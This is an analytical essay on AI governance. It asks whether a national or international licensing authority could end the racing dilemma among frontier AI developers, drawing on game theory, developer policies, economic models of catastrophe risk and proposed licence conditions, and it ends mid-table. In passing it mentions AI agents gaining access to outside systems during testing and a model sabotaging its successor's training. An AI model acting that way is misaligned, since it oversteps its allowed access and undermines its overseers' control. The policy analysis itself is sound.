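# Can a single licensing authority over frontier AI training remove the coordination problem between developers?

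## The race between developers and what a licence would change

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2026 the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, along with several firms in China. They compete for customers, staff and investment, and a company that releases a stronger model first attracts more of all three. Many of the people who run these companies also believe that the technology could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of human control, and that haste makes this more likely. A company that moves fast gets the benefit itself but exposes everyone, including its rivals, to the danger.

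One proposed remedy is a licensing authority, a public body that would have to approve a training run (the computation that produces or improves a model) before a developer could legally start it. Supporters expect it to hold all developers at once to a restraint that none will accept alone.

Some of the demand for restraint comes from inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Both help set their company's speed, yet they are asking a government for the means to reduce it. The usual explanation is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios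 used in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### A game with two developers

The prisoner's dilemma is a mathematical model of a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gives an example in the first chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990). Two herders share a meadow that can feed only a limited number of animals in a season. Each can graze half that number, or as many as he thinks he can sell at a profit. If both keep to half, each earns 10 units of profit. If neither does, they overgraze the meadow and each earns nothing. If only one does, he loses 1 unit and the other earns 11.

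In the AI version of the herders' problem, there are two developers, A and B. Each can hold back, training no faster than safety work can keep up, or race, training as fast as money and chips allow.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −1, B: 11 |
| **A races** | A: 11, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If A expects B to hold back, A earns 10 by holding back and 11 by racing, so A races. If A expects B to race, A loses 1 by holding back and gets zero by racing, so A still races. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other side does. B reasons the same way, so both get zero when they could have had 10 each. As Ostrom points out, this is only the third-best of the four results for either player, yet neither can improve on it by changing only its own choice.

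Racing always adds 1 to the racer's own payoff and takes 11 from the other developer's. The race therefore doesn't require either developer to be reckless or badly informed. Both know the whole table, and its payoffs already include the harm from the danger. Better information about B's plans would not change A's decision, because racing is A's best choice in both columns.

The figures are Ostrom's illustration, and nobody has measured their equivalents for AI companies. The argument needs only their order, in which racing alone is best for a developer, followed by joint restraint, a joint race, and being the only one to hold back. Real developers also differ from the herders: there are more than two of them, they are unequal in strength, and they choose their speed repeatedly and by degrees. Their small number may matter most. Ostrom cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that self-interested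 individuals will not serve a common interest unless somebody coerces them or the group is quite small, and that in middling groups much depends on how noticeable each member's conduct is. Frontier developers are few, which favours cooperation, but they train their models in private, which works against it by making their conduct harder to notice.

Ostrom distrusted how people used such models. The prisoners in the original story cannot change the district attorney's terms because they are in jail, but herders can often change the rules under which they graze. Analysts who treat herders as prisoners tend to conclude too quickly that only an outside power can help. Companies are more like herders, since they can sign contracts, admit one another's inspectors, or ask for a law. The table describes the pressure on developers under present rules, but it does not show which change of rules would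 relieve it.

### Dilemma or coordination

In AI policy, "coordination" covers two situations that call for different remedies. In a pure coordination game, the parties need only agree on one of several acceptable outcomes. Suppose A and B must each choose one of two formats for reporting security incidents. If they choose the same format, whichever it is, each gets 10, and if they choose different ones, each gets nothing. Once they have agreed on a format, neither can gain by switching, so a trade association could solve the problem by announcing which one to use.

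An agreement to hold back does not work like this. Once A and B have made it, each can still gain 1 unit by breaking it, whether or not the other keeps its word. For this reason game theorists treat a verbal promise in such a game as non-binding unless the model also contains some means of enforcing it. A licence is a remedy for the dilemma. It takes the option of racing away, or makes it expensive, and so changes the table itself. (Ostrom goes on to add a fining authority to the herders' game, and the result turns on how reliably the authority can tell who has broken the rule.)

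Much of the dispute over licensing depends on an intermediate case, in which a developer that races alone earns 9 instead of 11, with the other payoffs unchanged. This might happen because the risk it creates for itself outweighs the value of the lead. Each developer then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both developers would gladly be cautious if they could be sure of each other, but they lack trustworthy information about each other's conduct. Inspection might then be enough, without any power to punish. People who believe the true payoff is 11 will want an authority with sanctions, while those who believe it is 9 may think sanctions unnecessary. The payoff probably differs between companies and may change from year to year.

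Political scientists distinguish between anarchy, where no higher power can enforce agreements, and hierarchy, where a higher authority can bind the parties and punish breaches. Anarchy in this sense does not mean disorder, and states under it often keep their promises for years. American AI companies operate under hierarchy in most of their affairs, since courts enforce their leases and employment contracts. On the pace of training, however, they have been much closer to anarchy, restrained only by voluntary commitments. A national licence would bring hierarchy to the developers within one country's reach. Anarchy would remain between the United States and China, since no higher power can enforce an agreement between them.

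### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's explanation of why it gave up a safety pledge is the clearest statement of the dilemma by a developer. In September 2023 the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. As quoted by PC Gamer, the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever the models grew too fast for the company to follow its own safety procedures. The pledge was still in place in May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels.

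Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without it. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem" in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to be of use to the public. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The pausing developer's loss corresponds to the −1 in the table, but Ostrom's restrained herder loses only his own profit, whereas Anthropic maintains that its restraint would make the world as a whole less safe. That may well be true, though a company that did not want to fall behind would also find it convenient to believe.

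The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. An appendix lists the circumstances in which Anthropic would still delay its work. If it had clear evidence that no competitor was close to a highly capable model, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer thought its lead was significant. If it had strong evidence that every competitor at that level could make such an argument, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. It makes no promise in the appendix to delay if a close rival has poor safeguards. So Anthropic promises to hold back when B holds back or when there is no close B, but not when B races. A purely self-interested player of the herders' game would not promise even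 this much, since racing while B holds back yields 11 and holding back yields only 10. Either Anthropic thinks it is in something like the assurance game, or it cares about more than its place in the race.

In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) described two difficulties besides the dilemma that had led to the change. First, tests of dangerous capability had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this was not enough to show that the risk was high. Second, some of the safeguards it had foreseen for later models might be impossible for one company to build, such as security against the most capable state attackers, which a RAND report had called "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would have faced both difficulties too, though it would have had less to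 lose by waiting until they were resolved.

The old pledge bound Anthropic less than many readers supposed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI. A footnote had always contained an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to bring on a global catastrophe, but the second version widened it to any rival that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought an actual pause unlikely. They also report the worry that the pledge gave the company a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would have been so serious. On balance they prefer the new version, which they consider honest, but they argue that a company that believes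 its problem is collective action should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic then did. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing, so rivals cannot rely on it.

Anthropic has nevertheless since slowed down on its own. In November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models, postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei called the delays costly. In the two-developer game, neither developer slows down alone. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a reputation for responsible practice attracts staff and competitors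 copy the practice to keep their own. This may partly explain Anthropic's decision. If so, restraint has a benefit that the table omits. But six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with an open-ended pause, and Amodei considers the commercial race to the bottom "very real". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

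In June 2026, Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, a day after OpenAI argued in a report that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must settle the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Similarly, Anthropic writes in its own policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

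### What a licence is and where it could apply

The idea of licensing frontier AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that failed to meet safety standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) developed the idea in more detail. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and law, and also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They presented licensing as one option alongside voluntary certification and a supervisory authority with the power to fine. Licensing appealed to them because it applies before a developer acts, whereas a fine comes after a breach. They thought it warranted only for the most dangerous activities, where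 other approaches seemed inadequate, and feared it would be an excessive burden on the systems of that time.

A licence is a permission that the law requires before an activity begins, and that an authority can refuse, grant on conditions or withdraw. Airlines, power stations, drug manufacturers and banks all operate under licences of this kind. A licence can cover the activity, so that a developer applies for each training run, or the company, which then holds a general permit for as long as it follows the rules.

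Gregory Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) distinguishes three points at which the law could require a licence: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. His example is the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres in which it lets others train large models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A government could instead issue a single licence covering all three stages, which the developer would obtain before starting and could lose for misconduct at any stage. Or it could license only the release and make approval depend on how the developer had trained the model.

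Developers use a new model internally before releasing it, partly for research on the next model. This stage between training and release has become more important since Smith wrote. Anderljung and colleagues had already noted that internal use and small-scale testing blur the line between developing a model and deploying it, and that a company might never release some models. A licence for internal use would cover this stage. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary restraint at the same point.

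Licences for development are rarer than licences for sale, but they exist. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, undergo security assessments and admit inspectors. In both cases, the research is hazardous before a product exists. Anderljung and colleagues make the same argument about AI models, which a thief could steal or an employee could leak before release.

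### Registration, audit and release approval

Several milder instruments are often called licensing, and they affect the race in different ways. Registration requires a developer to tell the government what it is doing. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who summarised a series of workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, describe a registry to which companies would report the computation used for a model, its test results and their methods of managing risk. The government learns of the run but cannot forbid it, though a registry can still have some force if the law bans the sale or use of unregistered models. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company does what it claims or what a standard requires, but the consequences of a bad audit depend on some other rule. Registration and audits might be enough in an assurance game, because they give each side the information it lacks about the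 other. They would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because A races whatever it learns about B.

A regulator that approves releases can also refuse them, just as a medicines regulator can stop a company from selling a drug until it accepts the evidence from the company's trials. For AI, this would protect customers from unsafe models and make rushing less profitable. But developers would still decide how fast to train, and a company could use its new model to build the next one while it waits for approval. Anthropic seems to have come to a similar view. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in an October 2026 roadmap that policies against deploying dangerous models may need an added element on how quickly development proceeds.

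A training licence applies the earliest of these, before the run begins, and is also the hardest to write. Toner and Fist counted it among the measures governments were not ready for in 2023. The field had no mature risk-management practices that a licence could require, the agencies had little expertise, and a heavy burden might drive developers to build systems just outside the definition.

The effect of a licence also depends on its conditions. For a development licence, Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of protection against theft, registers of incidents and a risk assessment before each new run. These might delay a careless company by some weeks or months, but none of them limits how fast a company can advance. Elsewhere they mention a standard that would come closer to doing so, which is to avoid large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next. If an authority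 grants a licence to every applicant with good security and a sound risk assessment, A and B can both obtain one and keep racing. The payoffs in the table change only if the authority holds both to the same limit on pace and can enforce it, because then neither can get the 11 or be left with the −1.

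## The case for a national authority that binds every developer

If a government slows every developer by the same amount, none of them loses ground to the others. If developer A is four months ahead of developer B and a rule delays both by six months, A is still four months ahead and still attracts the customers who want the strongest model. Both companies wait longer for their income, but neither loses its place by being cautious. The case for a national licence rests on this point, and it requires an authority with power over every developer in the country, since a single exempt company could overtake the rest.

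In September 2026, after some of its AI agents had gained access to outside systems during testing, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, made the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", he wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company may make such a request out of self-interest, because a common constraint relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Economists and philosophers have built several models of that pressure, which also give some idea of how much a common rule could achieve.

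### Two models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Future of Humanity Institute report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for every team.

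In one case, the maximum capability is 1, so a team can make up for a lack of skill by being reckless, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, two teams each settle on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each settles on one fifth, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A team gives up precautions until the better chance of winning no longer outweighs the greater danger. Its own precautions matter only if it wins, and it is less likely to win against more rivals, so it has less reason to keep them.

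Suppose that an authority makes every team take complete precautions. The risk is then zero. The teams' ranking does not change because it depends only on differences between them, so the most capable team still wins and each team has the same chance of winning as before.

Information alone can increase the danger. In the same example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% when two teams can see each other's capability, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger was always lowest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. A registration scheme might settle an assurance game, but it could make a race of this kind worse if it showed developers how close their rivals were.

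*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) presents a more recent model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, and the risk goes up. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it might as well stay in and hope to win, Dziuda explains in an account of the research by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026).

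This result helps explain why executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, but it also complicates the design of a licence. Many proposals would ration computing power, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of resources on risk depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in the model, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can devote more to both safety and speed. An authority that cut every developer's supply of chips could therefore increase the risk if there were only a few developers. A limit on how developers divide their computing power between safety and speed avoids this problem.

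### Research, danger and the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the benefit of such a limit. Gan follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can take over all software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Progress accelerates during this period because AI does more and more of the research on its successors.

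In this model, each developer's computing power doubles every six months. The developer chooses a fixed share to use for capability research, safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Halving the capability research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish only from 18 months to 22.1. The delay is small because research needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast, and because a slower developer has more computing power when it reaches the later stages than a faster one had at the same point.

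The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, and if it happens at one developer, all three lose everything they stood to gain. Part of the risk comes from having a capable AI system in use and grows with every month. The rest comes from training stronger systems whose properties nobody yet knows, and depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks. Delay gives developers more of this knowledge by the time they reach each level of capability, but it also keeps them at that level for longer. In Gan's baseline the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the risk over the whole period.

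Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which the catastrophe occurs if it has not already happened. If the monthly hazards over the whole period sum to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

At the end, one developer wins a commercial prize, such as market leadership. Each of the three developers also has value that it keeps whether or not it wins. The prize is worth three times that value, so it is half of what the three stand to gain together. Finishing early improves a developer's odds but does not guarantee the prize, since customers may switch to a later model. If all three are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance.

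### The racing hurdle

A developer will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the danger enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle, and it depends on four numbers. N is the number of developers. The monthly discount rate, r, is the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by coming a month later. The contest sensitivity, k, measures how much a head start helps, with each month of lead multiplying a developer's odds against a rival by e^k. The prize share, p, is the prize as a fraction of everything the industry stands to gain. The baseline has N = 3, r = 0.25%, k = 7.5% and p = 0.5.

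Suppose that the three developers are level and one of them considers finishing a month later. Waiting for the payoff reduces its value by 0.25%. The developer's chance of winning also falls by k × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. If the prize is worth 3 and the developer's other value is 1, its expected payoff is 2, because it has a one-in-three chance of winning. Losing 1.7 points of that chance lowers the expected payoff by 0.05, or 2.5%. The month's delay therefore reduces the expected payoff by 2.75% in total. For N developers, the reduction is r + k(N−1)p/N.

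Let V be the amount by which the total hazard falls if all three delay by a month. A single developer's delay slows only one of the three, so it reduces the total by V/3. The other two benefit as much as the one that waits, but their benefit does not enter its calculation. It therefore accepts the month only if V/3 is at least 2.75%. Multiplying both sides by 3 gives the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + k(N−1)p = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%, or about 8.3% a month.

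Under a common rule, all three developers wait together. They get all of V, nobody's chance of winning changes, and they lose only the 0.25% for waiting. The hurdle is then r, one thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

The industry as a whole would gain twelve times what it lost from a month of delay that reduced the hazard by 3%. Each developer acting alone would still refuse, because the racing hurdle, the reduction a developer would require before accepting the delay, is 8.25%. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of that hurdle, the benefit to others that each developer ignores for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5. If a lottery awarded the prize without regard to speed, the hurdle would be only 0.75%.

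### Speed and risk under one rule

In the baseline, a month of delay saves more when developers are moving faster. They slow down until the saving from another month falls to their hurdle, so a lower hurdle means a slower pace. Gan's common rule sets the research share that is best for the three developers jointly.

| Situation | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
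| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt and stretches the takeoff period to almost six years. A national authority could hardly sustain that. If the rule can delay developers by at most a year, the risk falls only to 47%, a drop of 28 percentage points compared with 69 under the unlimited rule. The one-year limit is more realistic for a single country, because a foreign rival would use a longer delay to catch up.

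Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a limit that binds everyone. If one developer alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would bring if it bound everyone. Milder restraint does about as badly, since a developer that goes down to 10% alone gets 30% of what a common 10% limit would achieve. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful finding from the budget model, in which rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, that depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what developers have anyway, and the restraint is slight, rivals speed up instead.

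Under the same formula, the racing hurdle rises with the number of developers. With the prize and each company's other value unchanged, it is 5.0% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, because each newcomer is another rival from whom a fast developer can take the prize. An authority that licensed fewer companies would therefore weaken the race even without a speed limit, but two developers would still run a 53% risk, and the authority would be giving those two the market. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same as companies join. If each newcomer adds danger of its own, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

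A 75% risk is far above most published estimates, so Gan repeats the calculation from a racing risk of 25%. The racing hurdle drops to 1.7% a month, still nearly seven times the hurdle under a common rule, and the rule still cuts the risk from 25% to 3.8%. The contest for the prize accounts for 44% of that reduction, compared with 65% in the baseline. Both shares are averages, because the contest and the disregard for others' safety make each other worse, and the contest's share depends on which one is removed first.

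In the model, one other arrangement would slow developers as much as a common rule, without a speed limit: every developer would publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, because each developer's advances would be shared with the others. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

### What the numbers depend on

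Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Neither figure is a forecast, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both.

The contest sensitivity, k, was also not observed. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research and chose k to produce that result. We therefore can't use the baseline to predict how fast real companies would race. But it shows that if the danger is as high as 75%, impatience and disregard for others aren't enough to explain that pace, and the prize must also be part of the reason.

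But developers might race simply because they think the danger is smaller. At a 10% risk, a month of delay at the 50% research share reduces the hazard by 0.63%. This is below the 0.75% hurdle that applies when there is no contest, so developers would go at least that fast even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, though the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that allows for slower paths. Even at 5%, the reduction of 0.31% is above the common-rule hurdle of 0.25%, so the companies would still gain a little by slowing together, but they would have much less reason to submit to an authority to do it.

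The benefit of a common rule also depends on whether safety research works. If the research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, so racing developers would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. The length of the takeoff matters less. When Gan doubles it to 36 months and refits the model, a common rule still lowers the risk from 75% to 4%.

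The 69-month benchmark counts only the developers' own payoffs, so it is the best pace for the three companies under the model's assumptions. The best pace would be faster if the model also counted the customers who would wait years for better medicine or cheaper software, and slower if it counted the people who own no part of an AI company but would also suffer in a catastrophe. A government might therefore reasonably choose a different pace.

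Finally, the model has no foreign developers and assumes that everybody obeys the common rule. Obedience is a strong assumption, since a developer can gain by cheating, as in the herders' game. In the race, each developer has already sped up until another month of head start would gain it nothing. Under the common rule, a month gained in secret would still be worth the 2.75% calculated above, while the developer would lose less than 0.1% from the added danger.

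### Four rules that a licence could carry

A licence needs conditions that an authority can write down and check. The AI Futures Project offers four candidates, which it worked out in less than a week and calls tentative. It proposes starting with the easiest conditions and moving towards more ambitious ones as the government learns how to administer them.

The easiest option is a temporary pause. The government could order companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. A licensing authority could come close to this by refusing every new training run. The AI Futures Project regards a pause as a stopgap. Companies could produce training data in advance and use it when the pause ended, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A strict pause would also stop safety research. Exempting that research would be better,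 but inspectors would then have to distinguish it from capability research.

Compute minimums would let some research continue. In the group's example, a company must use at least 70% of its computing power for customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check these shares. The company would have to publish the results and most of the code from its safety research, so if it used the safety share to advance its capabilities, it would pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether an experiment was really about safety, which the company will always know more about than they do.

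The AI Futures Project admits it has not solved one problem with publication. A company afraid of leaks may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant to its actual models. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it as the arrangements improved. Developers could also abuse the customer minimum. An outside firm could use a developer's model to generate training data and sell the data back, so developers would have to stop buying such data and stop training on customers' conversations. The group also dislikes the timing of the delay. Fixed shares add most of the extra months while models are still fairly weak, but the group would prefer to have them near the end, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety work.

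The group could limit research models instead of setting compute minimums, but it would not do both. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a much shorter version of the same idea. The limit has the most effect if AI is greatly accelerating AI research, so people who doubt this will happen have little reason to object. It would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training. To enforce the limit, auditors would have to inspect what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be desirable, but each would give companies another way to disguise capability research. Like compute minimums, the limit restricts speed, which is only a rough proxy for danger.

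The most ambitious rule is a ceiling on risk. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the danger of a company's plans for the coming period, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best of its proposals if the government does it well. A company with strong evidence of safety could go ahead, and one that caught its model misbehaving would have good reason to withdraw it. The AI Futures Project concedes that 1% is an enormous risk to allow. By comparison, US aviation rules permit a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

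The ceiling is also the easiest of the four to corrupt. It depends on assessors who can put a number on an event that has never happened, while companies press them for a low number. A hostile government could use their judgement to punish a company it dislikes, which is harder with a compute minimum that applies to everyone. The assessors would look only a few months ahead, so companies might neglect safety research that takes years. The paper warns that a bad version of the ceiling could displace simpler rules that companies find harder to game.

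*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares the same proposals in a model with one developer and finds a further trade-off. Rules on how companies use their computing power fix the date at which capabilities arrive but leave the risk uncertain, while a risk ceiling does the reverse. If an authority sets a ceiling that it expects to delay capabilities by a year, the delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as expected, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A country that can accept a delay of only about a year would then have to give up the ceiling or its lead.

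The same calculations cast some doubt on the preference for late delay. Gan tested the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule every time to use a year of delay. Compute minimums lowered the probability of catastrophe in all ten cases, by between 15 and 71 points. The ceiling's effect ranged from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24, and the effect of the limit on research models ranged from a fall of 36 to a rise of 12. The ceiling and the research-model limit both put much of the delay near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. That helps if stronger AI makes safety research more productive, as the AI Futures Project expects, or if the danger continues after the takeoff. Until we know whether either is true, compute minimums look like the more cautious choice, even though the proposal ranks the ceiling higher.

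The pause is the only rule that the authority could easily apply by licensing individual training runs. The other rules govern how a company uses its computers from month to month, so the authority would have to make them conditions of a general permit that it could revoke.

### A licence without a speed limit

A requirement to spend more on safety research is one of the most demanding licence conditions that still let a developer set its own pace. It can work well for a developer without rivals. Gan (2026) calculates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly in the early months, could cut the risk from 75% to 51% while capabilities arrived on schedule.

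In Gan's model, competing developers respond to a safety requirement by speeding up their research. When all three must spend 25% on safety instead of 5%, they raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which is everything they have left, and the risk falls to 53.6%. The same requirement with a common limit on research brings the risk down to 4.1%. The developers also speed up when safety methods improve. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would be 63% at an unchanged pace, but they speed up and it ends at 66%. Their response is probably too strong in this model, because they earn nothing from customers along the way and so lose nothing by abandoning them, while real companies need the revenue.

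A fall from 75% to 53.6% would still be well worth having, and a government that could agree on nothing else should accept it. But a licence that doesn't limit speed does not solve the coordination problem, because developers would still race. More safety makes each month of speed less dangerous, while the head start is worth as much as before, so a developer has more reason to hurry. Audits and internal controls, such as those in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, leave the racing hurdle at 8.3% a month, and making them a legal condition of a licence would not lower it.

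## The case for an international authority

A national licence binds every developer in one country but none abroad. Any delay it imposes gives foreign developers time to catch up, and a government that knows this will hesitate to impose much delay. Supporters of an international authority conclude that a national licence only moves the dilemma from developers to governments. Two countries take the places of developers A and B in the herders' game. If racing is the better choice for each whatever the other does, each government will race by regulating its own companies lightly.

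A country that pauses alone may not keep its lead for long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. In Gan's model, a common rule limited to a year of delay removed much less of the danger than one without a time limit. A national authority with only six months before others caught up would achieve even less.

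Scher and the three other contributors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, have a further reason for wanting a worldwide agreement. They think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could plausibly cause human extinction if anyone built it before learning how to control it. One country that stayed out of the agreement could therefore undo the restraint of all the others.

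*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) starts from less extreme dangers. People in one country could use a model from another to design a chemical weapon or run a propaganda campaign, and thieves could copy the model itself. Competition among countries could also lead governments to weaken their rules. Purely national and regional approaches "will not be enough", according to GovAI's summary of the proposal, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*.

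A country that fears losing its lead needs an agreement only with the countries close behind it, but an agreement meant to prevent a single fatal mistake has to include everyone who could ever train such a model.

### Who would grant permission

Most proposals would require a developer to get permission to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Computation is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Regulators would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

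The simplest design leaves everything to national governments. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. To get one, it would have to explain how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. A data centre would need a compute licence if it could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, roughly the capacity of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were. Products that use a licensed model would need an application licence, granted automatically if they added no significant capability.

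The compute licence makes the training licence harder to evade. A data centre just small enough to operate without a compute licence would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations. ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities at any scale, including AI systems that improve other AI systems. That ban would directly affect the pace of development, because developers already use their models for research on the next ones.

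The other three designs in the table add something above the national regulator.

| Design | Who permits a run | Threshold | Who inspects | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | National regulator | 10^25 FLOP | National regulator | Loss of licences, deletion of the system, prosecution |
| Trager and colleagues | National regulator, in a country that an international body certifies | For example 10^24 FLOP | National regulator, or the international body at a country's request | Penalties for the firm; trade restrictions on a country that fails certification |
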